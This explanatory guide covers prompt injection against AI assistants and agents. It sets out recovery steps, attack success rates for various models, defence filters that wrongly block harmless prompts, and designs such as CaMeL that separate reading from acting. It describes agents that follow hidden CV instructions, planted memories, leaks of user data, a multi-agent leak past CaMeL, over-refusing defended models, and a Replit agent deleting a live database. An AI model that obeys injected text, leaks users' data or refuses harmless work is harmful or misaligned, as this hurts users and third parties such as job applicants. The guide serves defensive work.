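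After a prompt injection, the attacker may not have learned any passwords. Users need to change only the passwords that appeared in the chat or in a file or e-mail the tool could read, and those for accounts where the attacker could have obtained a reset link, as in Willison's example.

Before changing any passwords, the user should check the mailbox settings for unfamiliar forwarding rules. *What to do if you've been hacked*, a page from the UK government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, explains that such a rule sends criminals a copy of every e-mail, which lets them reset the victim's passwords. Australia's cyber security centre, the ACSC (2023), adds that criminals can use these rules to keep reading mail after a password change. It also tells victims to remove any login verification method they don't recognise, since the attacker may have added it.

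The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *What is email account compromise?* recommends changing the password before checking the mailbox rules. That order makes sense if a stranger may be logged in. If the problem began with an AI agent, checking the rules first takes a minute and keeps new password reset links from reaching the attacker.

Users should log out everywhere last, so that anyone still in the account needs the new password to get back in. This may take up to 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT*. People who have built software on OpenAI's models should also delete any exposed API keys, which let a program use their account.

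### What a new chat leaves behind

Starting a new chat is a good first response to a strange answer. The new conversation has a new context, so the injected text is no longer in front of the model. But several things outside the chat can bring the attack back or continue it:

| What remains | Why a new chat doesn't remove it | What to do in ChatGPT or the mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| A saved memory | ChatGPT stores it separately from the chat | Delete the memory and the chat it came from |
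| The old chat | ChatGPT may draw on past chats | Save a copy elsewhere, then delete the chat |
| An uploaded file | ChatGPT may use files in the user's Library | Delete the file from the Library |
| A connected account | The connection belongs to the user's account | Disconnect it |
| A scheduled task | It runs at its set time | Delete it on the Scheduled page |
| A forwarding rule | It is in the mailbox, outside the assistant | Delete it in the mailbox settings |

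A chat can also keep receiving material from outside. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a chat receiving new messages from a channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service. If the hostile text came through such a channel, more of it could arrive after the user has turned to something else.

A ChatGPT user who wants a cleaner start can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before the conversation begins, which keeps out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat also creates no memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

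Closing the browser tab does much less. The hostile text is still in the conversation when the user returns, and processing may continue on the provider's servers, as it could in the Copilot link attack. Telling the model to ignore the text is also weak, because the text stays in the context and the model may still follow it.

### A strange summary and no connected accounts

An assistant with no connected accounts might summarise a web page and end with an odd recommendation. Most strange summaries have innocent causes, so the user can save the reply, read the page and ask again in an unpersonalised temporary chat. If memory was on, the user can also check the stored memories, which takes another minute.

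After a suspected attack, users need to change a password only if they typed it into the chat or entered it on a page the assistant linked to. They should also consider what else the conversation contained, since an attack like Adversa AI's on Grok can leak that information even if no account is connected to the assistant.

At work, if the page looks hostile, a short note to the security team is enough. OWASP tells employers to teach staff that the size of the risk matters and that not every successful injection needs reporting or escalation.

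### A false memory

A planted memory, such as the false preference in Microsoft's example of the finance chief, takes more work to clean up because the assistant may have used it for weeks. After taking a screenshot, the user should look for the chat in which the memory first appeared, which may contain the link or file responsible. That chat can also cause the memory to return after the user deletes it. OpenAI warns that turning Memory off leaves past chats in place, and that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns Memory on again.

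The user therefore has to delete both the memory and the chat. Selecting "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information and does not delete its source. The same information may also be in an archived chat, a file or a connected app.

A false memory can be hard to find. ChatGPT's older memory system keeps a list of separate entries, while the newer one continually updates a broad summary that OpenAI says may omit details. The "Sources" shown below a reply can help, but they may not include everything that influenced it. Someone who can't find where a false preference came from may prefer to clear all of ChatGPT's memory and delete the suspicious chats.

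Other assistants have different menus. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can review and delete memories under the personalisation settings for chat, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*.

The last step is to review the advice the assistant gave while the memory was in place. The article's example of a planted memory has a date, so a user would know how far back to look. The finance chief would need to compare the cloud suppliers again, using prices and terms from the suppliers themselves.

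### An agent that sent an e-mail

Now suppose that the recruiter's agent can read and send mail. At 10:00 the recruiter finds a message in the sent folder that nobody asked for, addressed to a stranger, with the other applicants' contact details attached. The times below are invented, but they show how the steps fit together:

| Time | What the recruiter does | Why at this point? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Stops the agent and pauses its scheduled tasks | It may be about to send more |
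| 10:02 | Disconnects the mailbox and file storage | Another chat or task could still use them |
| 10:05 | Saves the chat, the sent message and the CV, and notes the times | Later steps will remove some of the traces |
| 10:15 | Phones the security team | They can preserve logs and start on any legal duties |
| 10:20 | Checks sent and deleted mail, forwarding rules, shared files and purchases | The message may be only part of the damage |
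| 11:00 | Deletes false memories, unknown tasks and unwanted forwarding rules | The evidence is now safe |
| 11:15 | Changes exposed passwords and logs out everywhere | Reset links no longer go to the attacker |
| 11:45 | Checks that old sessions have ended | Logging out can take half an hour |
| Afternoon | Helps the employer warn the applicants | They can watch for fraud |
| Next day | Reads the CVs and redoes the shortlist | The same hidden line may have changed the ranking |

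The security team may find evidence that the recruiter can't. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, authorised administrators of some workplace versions can see the requests the assistant sent to an app and information about the response. The employer's settings determine how long these records are kept, which is another reason to phone early.

The recruiter should also open every scheduled task, including familiar ones. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* says that each task shows its latest result and run history, so the recruiter can see whether a daily briefing has been doing anything else. Deleting the chat behind a task only pauses the task, according to CMOtech US, so the recruiter has to delete the task as well.

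If the agent wrote to anyone else, the user should warn them to distrust recent messages from the account. The NCSC's *Recovering hacked accounts* (2025) recommends this after any hack, along with checking bank statements and shopping accounts. Anyone who has lost money should tell their bank and report the crime.

OWASP would probably treat this leak as serious even though the agent did little else wrong. Its scheme rates an incident from 1 to 4 on several kinds of impact, and the highest score determines the severity. For a critical incident, its example targets are starting containment within 15 minutes, removing the cause within four hours and restoring the service within eight. These targets are suggestions for organisations with a response team, and the recruiter may have found the message days after the agent sent it.

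When reconnecting the mailbox, the employer should give the agent permission only to read.

### When staff find a jailbreak in a transcript

Staff who run a customer chatbot have a different job, because the suspected attacker is one of its users. They first need to find out whether the chatbot only wrote something it shouldn't have or also took an action, such as opening a customer's record. They need to report a disclosed record immediately, but an off-topic poem may need only a note in the log.

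Before changing anything, they should save the whole exchange, including the user's exact messages and the chatbot's unedited replies. The Coalition for Secure AI also lists as useful the model version, the documents the chatbot retrieved, every tool it used, and the time and session. They should save the system prompt too, since somebody may edit it the next day. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that without such logs, it can be hard to prove what data an attacker accessed. Transcripts can contain customers' private details, so the saved copies should be protected too.

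What to disable depends on how the text got in. In the Coalition's sample procedure, staff suspend the session if the text came from a user, and filter or remove the document if the text came from one the chatbot retrieved. They take the agent offline if somebody has tampered with its configuration. A chatbot with a memory needs a reset, and if a chatbot can act, staff should disable its tools until they understand what happened. A car dealer's chatbot that can only talk might stay online with stricter filters, but one that can issue refunds should lose that ability during the investigation.

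Pasting the transcript into another assistant to find out what happened may expose that assistant to the same attack, because a jailbreak transcript contains text that has already worked on one model. The Coalition cautions that attackers can target AI analysis tools too. Staff who want an AI tool to analyse the transcript should use an isolated one with no access to other systems.

OWASP suggests a standard form for the internal report, covering when and how staff found the incident, which system it affected, its impact, what they have done and whom they have told. If the jailbreak exposes a weakness in the model, the company should tell the provider privately and remove personal data from the examples it sends. The company may also have to report a leak of personal data to a regulator. Reporting deadlines differ by country and industry, so the Coalition advises getting legal counsel.

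Before restoring the chatbot, staff should try to reproduce the attack against the repaired version, many times and in different wordings.

### What recovery cannot undo

Disclosure is the hardest harm to repair. The recruiter can ask the stranger to delete the applicants' details, but has no way to check whether the stranger has done so or made copies first. Deleting the message from the sent folder leaves the recipient's copy in place and removes evidence.

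Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT doesn't take back information already shared with it, even if the app is legitimate. OpenAI says app providers handle the data they receive under their own terms. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

If a password or bank card number leaks, the user can make it useless by changing the password or having the bank replace the card. Nobody can replace a medical history or a home address, so the most useful response is to quickly tell the people affected exactly what leaked.

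Other damage varies in how easily it can be reversed. A user may recover deleted files from a backup or the bin, and a shop may refund a purchase. A wrong decision can be harder to reverse. If the recruiter's employer has already hired the candidate with the hidden line, correcting the ranking won't give the job to the applicant who should have had it.

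## Which attacks can users not stop, and who can?

Good habits protect only people who can use them. An agent may work while its user is asleep, or send data away before anything appears on the screen. It may harm someone who has never used the tool, such as a job applicant, and an employer may control the setting that would have prevented the harm. In these cases, protection has to come from the provider that trains the model, the developer that builds the tool around it, or the organisation that chooses the tool.

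### Where a user's habits don't reach

If an agent that sorts the inbox overnight has to ask for permission, its work waits until the owner wakes up, so the owner will be tempted to let it act without asking. No human then checks a hostile e-mail that arrives during the night. The owner can limit the agent's access beforehand, but can't refuse an action during the task.

Even a user who is watching the assistant can't stop an attack that takes their data before they see the response. In Adversa AI's demonstration, Grok had already sent the user's prompts to a stranger's server by the time the user could read the summary.

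The recruiter's tool can harm people who aren't its users. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a CV with a hidden instruction to ignore candidates who worked for a certain company. Those candidates lose their chance because of a line in someone else's CV. They can't inspect the tool and may not know that the employer uses one. The same is true of a customer whose records a company's chatbot gives to another customer.

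Some users are present during an attack and at risk from it, but don't have the control needed to stop it. An administrator may have connected the assistant to the company's files, with no way for staff to disconnect it. When one agent passes work to others, the user may interact only with the first agent and never see the instructions it gives the rest.

### What providers can do to the model

Providers train models to rank instructions, with the developer's above the user's and both above anything in a document. In one method, SecAlign, trainers show the model a document that contains an injected instruction, along with two possible replies, one that does the original task and one that obeys the injection. Training makes the first kind of reply more likely but does not rule out the second.

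Providers also put safeguards around the model. OpenAI lists link checks and sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment where it can do less damage). It also has people attack its systems and pays outsiders who report new injection routes. Such safeguards can matter as much as the model. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against a program that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

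### Attack success rates in 2026

Newer models do much better. Developers publish their safety tests in documents called system cards, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports that prompt injection resistance improved more than anything else in its tests of agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results of a test of indirect injections by the security company Gray Swan:

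| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. But an attacker who can write to many people doesn't need a high rate. If 0.2% held for an e-mail that reached 100,000 assistants, about 200 of them would follow it. The test belongs to another company, but Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, in which its own models came first.

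The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on browser agents succeeded in 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a weakness in, say, one in a hundred.

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the kind of task. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

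Outside tests are a useful check on these reports. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, from March 2026, describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need to know which assistant the victim uses.

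According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held this kind of competition repeatedly, most recently in August, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a US government centre and the main developers. A newer contest offers prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give more realistic results than tests of a model on its own.

Published defences have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them, so even a very low rate describes only the attacks that somebody has tried.

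### Filters that block harmless text

A defence can also fail by blocking legitimate work. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) found that trained defences often react to what attacks usually look like rather than to what a text is meant to do.

The researchers first tested two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, along with versions of each trained to resist injections. They put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt. On a general-knowledge test, one defended version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Injected instructions usually come after the genuine task, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came later. People often ask two questions in one message, so this would be a serious fault in a real assistant.

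The researchers also tested five separate filters that label text as safe or unsafe before it reaches a model. They used ordinary harmless prompts, and then 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". Finally, they removed those words from the 113 prompts and tried again:

| Filter | Blocked ordinary harmless prompts | Blocked harmless prompts with trigger words | Blocked the same prompts without those words |
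|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper's main claim is that a single trigger word raises wrong refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing the first two columns, which used different prompts. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, in which the effect ranges from 30 percentage points for ProtectAI v2 to less than one for Deepset. Trigger words therefore explain only part of the problem, but the error rates are high whatever the cause. A company that put Lakera Guard in front of a chatbot with 10,000 harmless messages a day would block about 900 of them, if those messages resembled the ordinary prompts. Messages containing a trigger word, such as a question about how to override a heating timer,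 would be more likely to be blocked.

These results cover particular open models and filters, and providers' current systems may make fewer mistakes. Still, they show why a buyer should ask how often a filter blocks harmless text as well as how many attacks it catches.

### Why privileges should depend on who wrote the text

David C recommends that developers rely mainly on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have.

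Suppose an e-mail assistant has permission to search its user's files and send mail, and it opens a message from a stranger. The stranger has no right to search those files or send mail in the user's name, so the software should withdraw both permissions before the model reads the message. If the message contains an instruction to forward a contract, the model may try to follow it but will be unable to send anything.

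The restriction has to last as long as the stranger's text can influence the model. If the software restored the assistant's powers for the next request while the message was still in the context, it would only delay the attack. The same applies to any note the assistant saved to its memory because of the message. If a context contains text from several people, it is safest to allow only actions that every one of them is permitted to take.

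For the recruiter's tool, the rule means that a model reading one candidate's CV shouldn't be able to open the others or send e-mail, because the candidate can't do those things either. A customer-service chatbot should be able to open only the signed-in customer's orders. The software can enforce this through the customer's login, however persuasively the customer writes.

The rule is harder to apply when a task needs both powers. A user may want an assistant to use recent e-mails to answer a colleague's question, which means reading the colleague's text, searching private mail and sending a reply. Developers then have to divide the work so that the part that reads the messages can't take actions.

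### Six designs that separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Google and IBM, set out six ways to do this. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. None of the designs depends on detecting an attack, and each gives up some usefulness:

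| Design | How it works | What it costs | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't help with requests the developer didn't foresee | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | It can't change the plan because of what it finds | Alter the content of a planned e-mail |
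| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a limited answer, such as a number | It can't freely compare documents | Make a document's own answer false |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | The planner can't react to what the text says | Make the reader return false information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before the program handles any data | The program has to anticipate everything | Alter the data that the program handles |
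| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | The answer can't take account of the deleted details | Influence the first step, such as a search |

The last design would have suited the Chevrolet dealer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks for a quote and tries to talk the chatbot into a large discount. The model turns the request into a search for current offers, and the software then removes the customer's message, so the argument for a discount is no longer in the model's context when it writes the quote.

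One design suggested for recruiters is map-reduce. A separate model reads each CV and returns only fixed fields, such as years of experience, or a score, and another part of the tool sorts the results. An instruction hidden in a CV can still raise that candidate's score, but it can't affect how the tool reads the other CVs. Other applicants may still lose a place to a candidate with a false score, so the recruiter has to check the top CVs against what the tool reported.

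### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of it. With the recruiter's tool as the example, it would work like this:

1. The recruiter asks the tool to find the best candidate and send an invitation.
2. A planning model sees this request but none of the CVs. It writes a short program that reads each CV, compares the candidates' experience and e-mails the winner.
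3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the experience and e-mail address from each CV.
4. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each action, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules. It might, for example, refuse to send other applicants' details to an address that came from a CV.

A hidden line in a CV reaches only the second model. It can make that model report twenty years' experience, but it can't add a step to the program. The labels cover attacks that change the data, such as the address a file is sent to, without changing the steps.

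### What CaMeL costs, and what came next

In published tests, CaMeL has blocked nearly every attack, but it has also kept agents from completing many legitimate tasks. AgentDojo is a standard set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a newer system that lets the agent react to what it finds. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports that CaMeL completed about 30% of tasks with the small model GPT-4o mini, less than half the share the model completed without a defence. Both papers promote a rival system, so their researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

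Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs on banking tasks with its rules switched on, about half as many as without them. The rules were so strict that many of the tasks were impossible.

The loss seems to shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a set of industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But they ran CaMeL without the rules on data, so a company that needs those rules would probably lose more.

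Their main finding was a gap in CaMeL's protection. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of all the job applicants. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to e-mail the information to an outsider. The first two agents correctly treated the entry as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and e-mailed the applicants' details to the outsider. The person who asked for the summary was not involved in that exchange and had no chance to refuse.

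Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new version. The researchers don't claim that this makes a system immune. No attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. They say this may be due to the attacks used in the test, since stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every leading model.

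Two other successors make the method easier to trust. CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before any step runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the software can find a path that skips the approval and have the model repair the program. After finding ways to leak secrets past CaMeL's tracking, Garby and colleagues built a system with a machine-checked proof that untrusted or secret data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly allows it.

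Attacks on the system succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a bill and pay it, and the attacker had changed the bill. These defences can't help in such cases because acting on the document was the task, so somebody has to know whether the bill is genuine.

Few people can choose this kind of protection today. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 let users label data by how much they trust it. Some products may separate trusted from untrusted text internally, but a buyer would have to ask the vendor.

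### What employers decide

An employer chooses the tool and its settings, often before staff see it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend agents built for a specific task, because a developer can restrict a tool that only scores CVs much more tightly than a general assistant. An employer who only needs CV scores has little reason to buy a general assistant and train staff to use it carefully.

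According to Wang and colleagues, the coding agent Aider runs without a sandbox by default, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a sealed environment without network access. The open setting is more convenient, but Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025 with no attacker involved, which they trace to a configuration that gave the agent too much access during development work. An employer can start with the restricted setting and grant access when a task needs it.

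Employers should also check who or what enforces their rules. Many agents accept a file of instructions, such as "never touch customer data". Wang and colleagues point out that the agent's own model interprets these instructions, so an injection that misleads the model can also defeat them.

Unattended agents need someone to watch their logs. David C advises recording the model's inputs and outputs and every tool use, and investigating failed actions in particular. Attackers usually need several tries to make an injection work, so a series of refused requests overnight may be the first sign of an attack that hasn't yet succeeded.

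### Who should bear the cost?

Wang and colleagues make the best case for keeping users involved. A user who says "fix this bug" leaves out most of what an agent needs to know about which risks are acceptable, and no model can supply information that nobody gave it. The same injection may also fool a second model that judges the agent's actions, but software can easily check a user's rule that the agent may read only one folder. The two payments in Garby and colleagues' tests support this argument, since only a person familiar with the bill could have stopped them.

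But this mostly supports letting users set limits, and much less asking them to watch for attacks. Wang and colleagues accept that the present arrangements work badly, partly because of approval fatigue. Even an alert user can miss some attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a draft e-mail that carries stolen data in invisible characters, so the user reads it, sees nothing wrong and approves it.

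In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the effort it demands outweighs the harm it would spare them. The people who write the advice don't have to make that effort. His argument fits permission requests well. When unsafe actions are rare, people using the more informative requests that Hossain and colleagues tested would spend hours reading for each unsafe action they stopped.

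The objection is weaker against advice that takes a minute and only has to be followed once, such as disconnecting an unused mailbox. It also covers only whether the effort is worthwhile for the user. A recruiter who doesn't check the CVs saves time, but a rejected applicant bears the loss, so skipping the check may be rational for the recruiter and still unfair to the applicant. That is a reason for the employer to require the check and allow paid time for it, since advice alone gives the recruiter little incentive.

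Users and companies should therefore be responsible for what they can control. It is reasonable to expect users not to hand over a password or connect a bank account needlessly, but much less reasonable to blame them for an instruction they couldn't see, in a tool whose access they couldn't change. On this view, Anthropic goes too far in holding users responsible for everything its browser agent does, because only Anthropic can retrain the model or repair the safeguards. When an employer's tool leaks applicants' details, the employer and the developer should be held responsible, even if an employee clicked "allow".
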